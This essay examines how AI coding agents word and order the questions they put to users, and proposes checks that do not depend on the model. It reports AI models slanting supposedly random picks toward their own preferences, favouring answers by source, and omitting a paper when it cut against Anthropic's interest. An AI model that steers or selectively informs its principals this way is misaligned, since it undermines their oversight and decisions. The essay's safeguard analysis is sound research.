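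Cheng and colleagues link the harmful changes to what they call rhetorical misalignment, in which a model presents information in a way that leads people to worse decisions. Their experiment with people can't isolate this effect, because no participant read the same information in neutral words. Participants may have changed their answers because of the model's conclusion, because they trusted an AI system, or because they had second thoughts. The experiment can't rule out second thoughts because no group answered again without reading anything.

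The results suggest that the model's conclusion influenced participants. Among those who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, compared with 5.6% when it was right. The most common pattern in participants' explanations, found in 58.9% of those coded, was deference to the AI system as a reliable or expert source. Such deference is a reaction to the source of the advice rather than its wording, and it was often sensible, since the models were right in 65% of cases and the participants' first answers in 45.7%. Participants wrote their explanations after learning the correct answers, so hindsight may have affected them.

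Some cases do look like effects of emphasis. In 19 of them, a participant chose a wrong answer after reading an analysis that reached the right one. One participant had correctly answered a question about cervical cancer, then switched because a phrase about "normal cell cycle regulation" seemed to point to another option. But the phrase also contained information, so a plainly worded analysis with the same information might have had the same effect.

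Cheng and colleagues did control the information in a simulation. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 play two decision-makers, one told to reason carefully and one told to show common human biases. Both read analyses that different models had written from the same facts. The biased decision-maker scored 6.1 points lower than the careful one with Llama 3.1 8B's analyses, but only 0.4 points lower with GPT-5.1's. These gaps are between two readers of the same text, so they don't measure the effect of wording. Measuring that would require comparing one reader's scores on differently worded texts.

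A smaller check did vary the wording, using 60 simplified problems. The biased decision-maker showed the relevant bias 91% of the time with neutral wording and 92–94% of the time with wording designed to trigger it. Because this simulated reader was biased almost regardless of the wording, it is a poor tool for measuring how wording affects people.

The study is good evidence that people often change their decisions after reading a model's text, usually for the better, but not that the model's wording caused the harmful changes. A split-ballot experiment could settle whether it did by giving half the participants a neutral restatement of the same analysis.

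### How coding agents consult their users

Coding agents already ask their users many questions, and their developers have written rules for how to do it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as of October 2026. Under these instructions, the model can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options and an explanation of each option. If the model recommends an option, it should "make that the first option in the list" and add "(Recommended)" to the label.

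The model endorses its preferred answer and also lists it first, the position that people reading a list tend to favour. A pollster would avoid both. How much the position adds is unclear, because the large primacy effect in the General Social Survey came from a card with 13 items, and a list of three may have a much smaller one.

There are still good reasons for the rule. A pollster wants to know what people think, while someone choosing a software library may want to know what the agent thinks. The label also discloses the agent's preference, which is better than quietly putting the preferred option first. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026) explains that the team built the tool to make answering easier, because answering questions in plain text seemed to take users too long. The post discusses how well the model used the tool, but not whether the order or the label affected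 users' choices.

Making a question easier to answer is useful when someone is choosing a date format. It is less desirable when they are deciding whether to delete customer accounts, because people who want to finish quickly are most likely to take the first acceptable option. An agent could label its recommendation and still let a program shuffle the options, which would also let the developer measure the effects of label and position separately.

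When Claude Code wants to run a command, its instructions also require it to explain in plain words what the command does, without ever using words like "complex" or "risk". According to the instructions, users often read this description without seeing the command. The rule may prevent needless alarm about routine commands, and one of the examples describes a command as discarding all local changes. But the model can't call that command risky, even if those changes are the only copy of a week's work. Any bias here would come from the developer's instructions, so a model could reproduce it even if it knew every rule of neutral wording and resisted every wording effect.

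### Checks that don't rely on the model

Several safeguards work whether or not the model is consistent or well-intentioned. They take time, so they make most sense for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

The simplest safeguard is to have an ordinary program randomize the order of the options. Another test in *Value Leakage* shows why the model shouldn't do the shuffling. In it, models had to pick one of two leisure activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly when asked separately, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and how often it picked them. Access to a clock, whose digits could have served as random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53. Models sometimes read the time first and then decided which digits would stand for which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14.

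The ratings might partly reflect the models' estimates of what was good for the friends, but a supposedly random choice shouldn't depend on that either. If a model shuffled the answers to its own approval requests, it could similarly favour the order that suited it and still call the order random.

The question should also have no preselected answer. A pre-ticked box, or a countdown that ends in approval, lets silence count as consent. *Morae* (2025), an agent that operates apps for its users, has instructions to point out any value an app has filled in by default, explain what accepting it would mean, and ask for confirmation if the user's request doesn't settle the matter. Claude Code's question tool stops the agent until the user answers. Similarly, an agent that asks for approval should not act unless the user answers.

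A person or another model can write the question without knowing which answer the agent prefers. The grading test in *Value Leakage* supports hiding the preference instead of asking the writer to be fair. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had to pick the best of several answers from a file that attributed them to different models. Both favoured answers attributed to more capable models, although one model had written them all. An instruction to load only the information appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. When the instruction named the columns to load, leaving out the models' names, neither agent was biased.

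Blinding can fail if the agent summarises the case for the second author, because the summary may reveal what the agent wants or omit facts that count against it. The second author should therefore work from the original records where possible. A second copy of the same model may share the agent's preferences and produce the same slant without any hint, so a person or another developer's model is a safer choice.

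Principals also need a way to reject the question. Claude Code always adds an "Other" option where users can type their own answer, and so do the terminal agent described above and the tool in LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that clarifies what its user wants. In one, a simulated user has to choose the closest of three options even if none fits. In the other, the user can write a correction instead. If users can't correct the options, the agent may record a preference they don't have and then act on it.

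An "Other" option may not be enough in an approval request, because typing takes more effort than clicking, and a manager in a hurry may settle for a poor option. Buttons for "I need more information" and "This question is based on a mistake" would make rejecting the question as easy as answering it. The first button would serve the same purpose as the "don't know" option in the poll about the invented Public Affairs Act.

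### An example with 400 approval requests

Random order also lets a company measure how much the order matters. Suppose an agent sends its managers 400 approval requests over several months (all numbers here are invented). A program puts "approve" first in a random half of them and second in the other half. The managers approve 156 of 200 requests (78%) when "approve" comes first and 132 of 200 (66%) when it comes second. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its standard error is

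$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{200}+\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{200}}\approx 0.0445$$

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, or about 3 to 21 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 4 points on either side would take about 1,900 requests. If one manager answered most of the requests, the result would also be weak evidence about the other managers.

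If the order never pushes anyone towards the second option, managers would approve 66% of requests in either order and reject 22% in either order. The order would decide the remaining 12%, or 48 of the 400. An agent that controlled the order could expect about 312 approvals by always putting "approve" first, and about 264 by always putting it second.

Shuffling prevents the agent from exploiting those 48 requests, but it doesn't improve the decisions, because they now depend on chance. Pollsters mainly care about totals, but an agent carries out each answer. An approval that depended on option order can still lead to accounts being deleted, even if the overall approval rate is unbiased. The company also can't tell from the data which 48 requests these were. If satisficing is the cause, the gap should be larger for requests that managers answered within a few seconds, and the company could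 start by slowing those down.

For a serious one-off decision, averages don't help, and the principal should see both versions. The agent could say both that a data migration will preserve 9,400 of 10,000 customer records and that it will destroy 600. If two people have the authority to decide, the agent can send each a different version and have them answer separately. If they disagree, they should discuss the decision before anyone acts, although the disagreement may come from a real difference of opinion rather than the wording.

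When there is only one decision-maker, asking twice in a row is a weaker test. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, participants' answers to one framing problem apparently influenced their answers to the next. Showing both descriptions together and asking for one answer is better, although it doesn't guarantee a good decision.

### What checks on wording miss

All of these checks apply to a question the agent has already decided to ask. Suppose the agent asks the manager, "Should I delete the 600 inactive accounts now or at the end of the month?" The wording is plain, a program can shuffle the options, and a second author with the same brief might write the same sentence. But the agent has already decided that the accounts should be deleted. The manager could use "Other" to object, but only after noticing that keeping the accounts isn't listed as an option.

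An agent can also influence a decision through which facts it includes. In another test from *Value Leakage*, a user who was considering leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but less interesting one asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which makes moving look better. Claude Fable 5 mentioned this paper in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A reader who checked each reply for loaded words would not have noticed the omission.

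The agent also decides whether to ask at all. Claude Code's instructions reserve questions for decisions that are the user's to make. When there is a conventional default, the model should choose the obvious option, mention it and carry on. Without some rule like this, users would be interrupted constantly, but the rule lets the model decide what counts as obvious. An agent that considered deleting old accounts routine would not write the approval request that the other checks are meant to protect.

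Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2 helped a simulated shopper look for a dress. It asked 20 questions, eight of them before looking at the catalogue, and the shopper could answer only some of the 20. It made faster progress once it described actual dresses, because the shopper then learned which features mattered to them. The paper argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Doing so would give the agent's descriptions more influence, since a shopper can't develop a preference about a feature the agent never mentions.

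Even a well-chosen, balanced question can make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two questions from an AI assistant, each of which offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback for both. Everyone then received recommendations, two-thirds of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a recommended lock might take two weeks to arrive when the requirement was installation within a week.

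| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, ones with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Among the people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They also pointed out errors on those topics less often (23% against 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a topic has been dealt with once the assistant has asked about it.

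People may also have accepted more because the recommendations suited them better. The recommendations matched people's stated preferences on the topics the assistant had asked about, and a random preference on the others. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the participants didn't have to live with their choices. Either way, asking a manager when to delete the accounts could make the manager less likely to notice that the agent had chosen the wrong ones.

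Checking an agent's choice of questions requires more than reading the questions it asked. The principal can decide in advance which kinds of action always need approval, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is routine. Before seeing the agent's list, a second author can read the original records and list the decisions that need the principal's attention.

The principal can also audit decisions that the agent made alone. If an auditor checked a random 60 of 300 such decisions and found that 3 should have gone to the manager, the estimated share would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14% (again, the numbers are invented). The sample should come from the system's action log, because a list compiled by the agent could leave out decisions it judged not worth mentioning.
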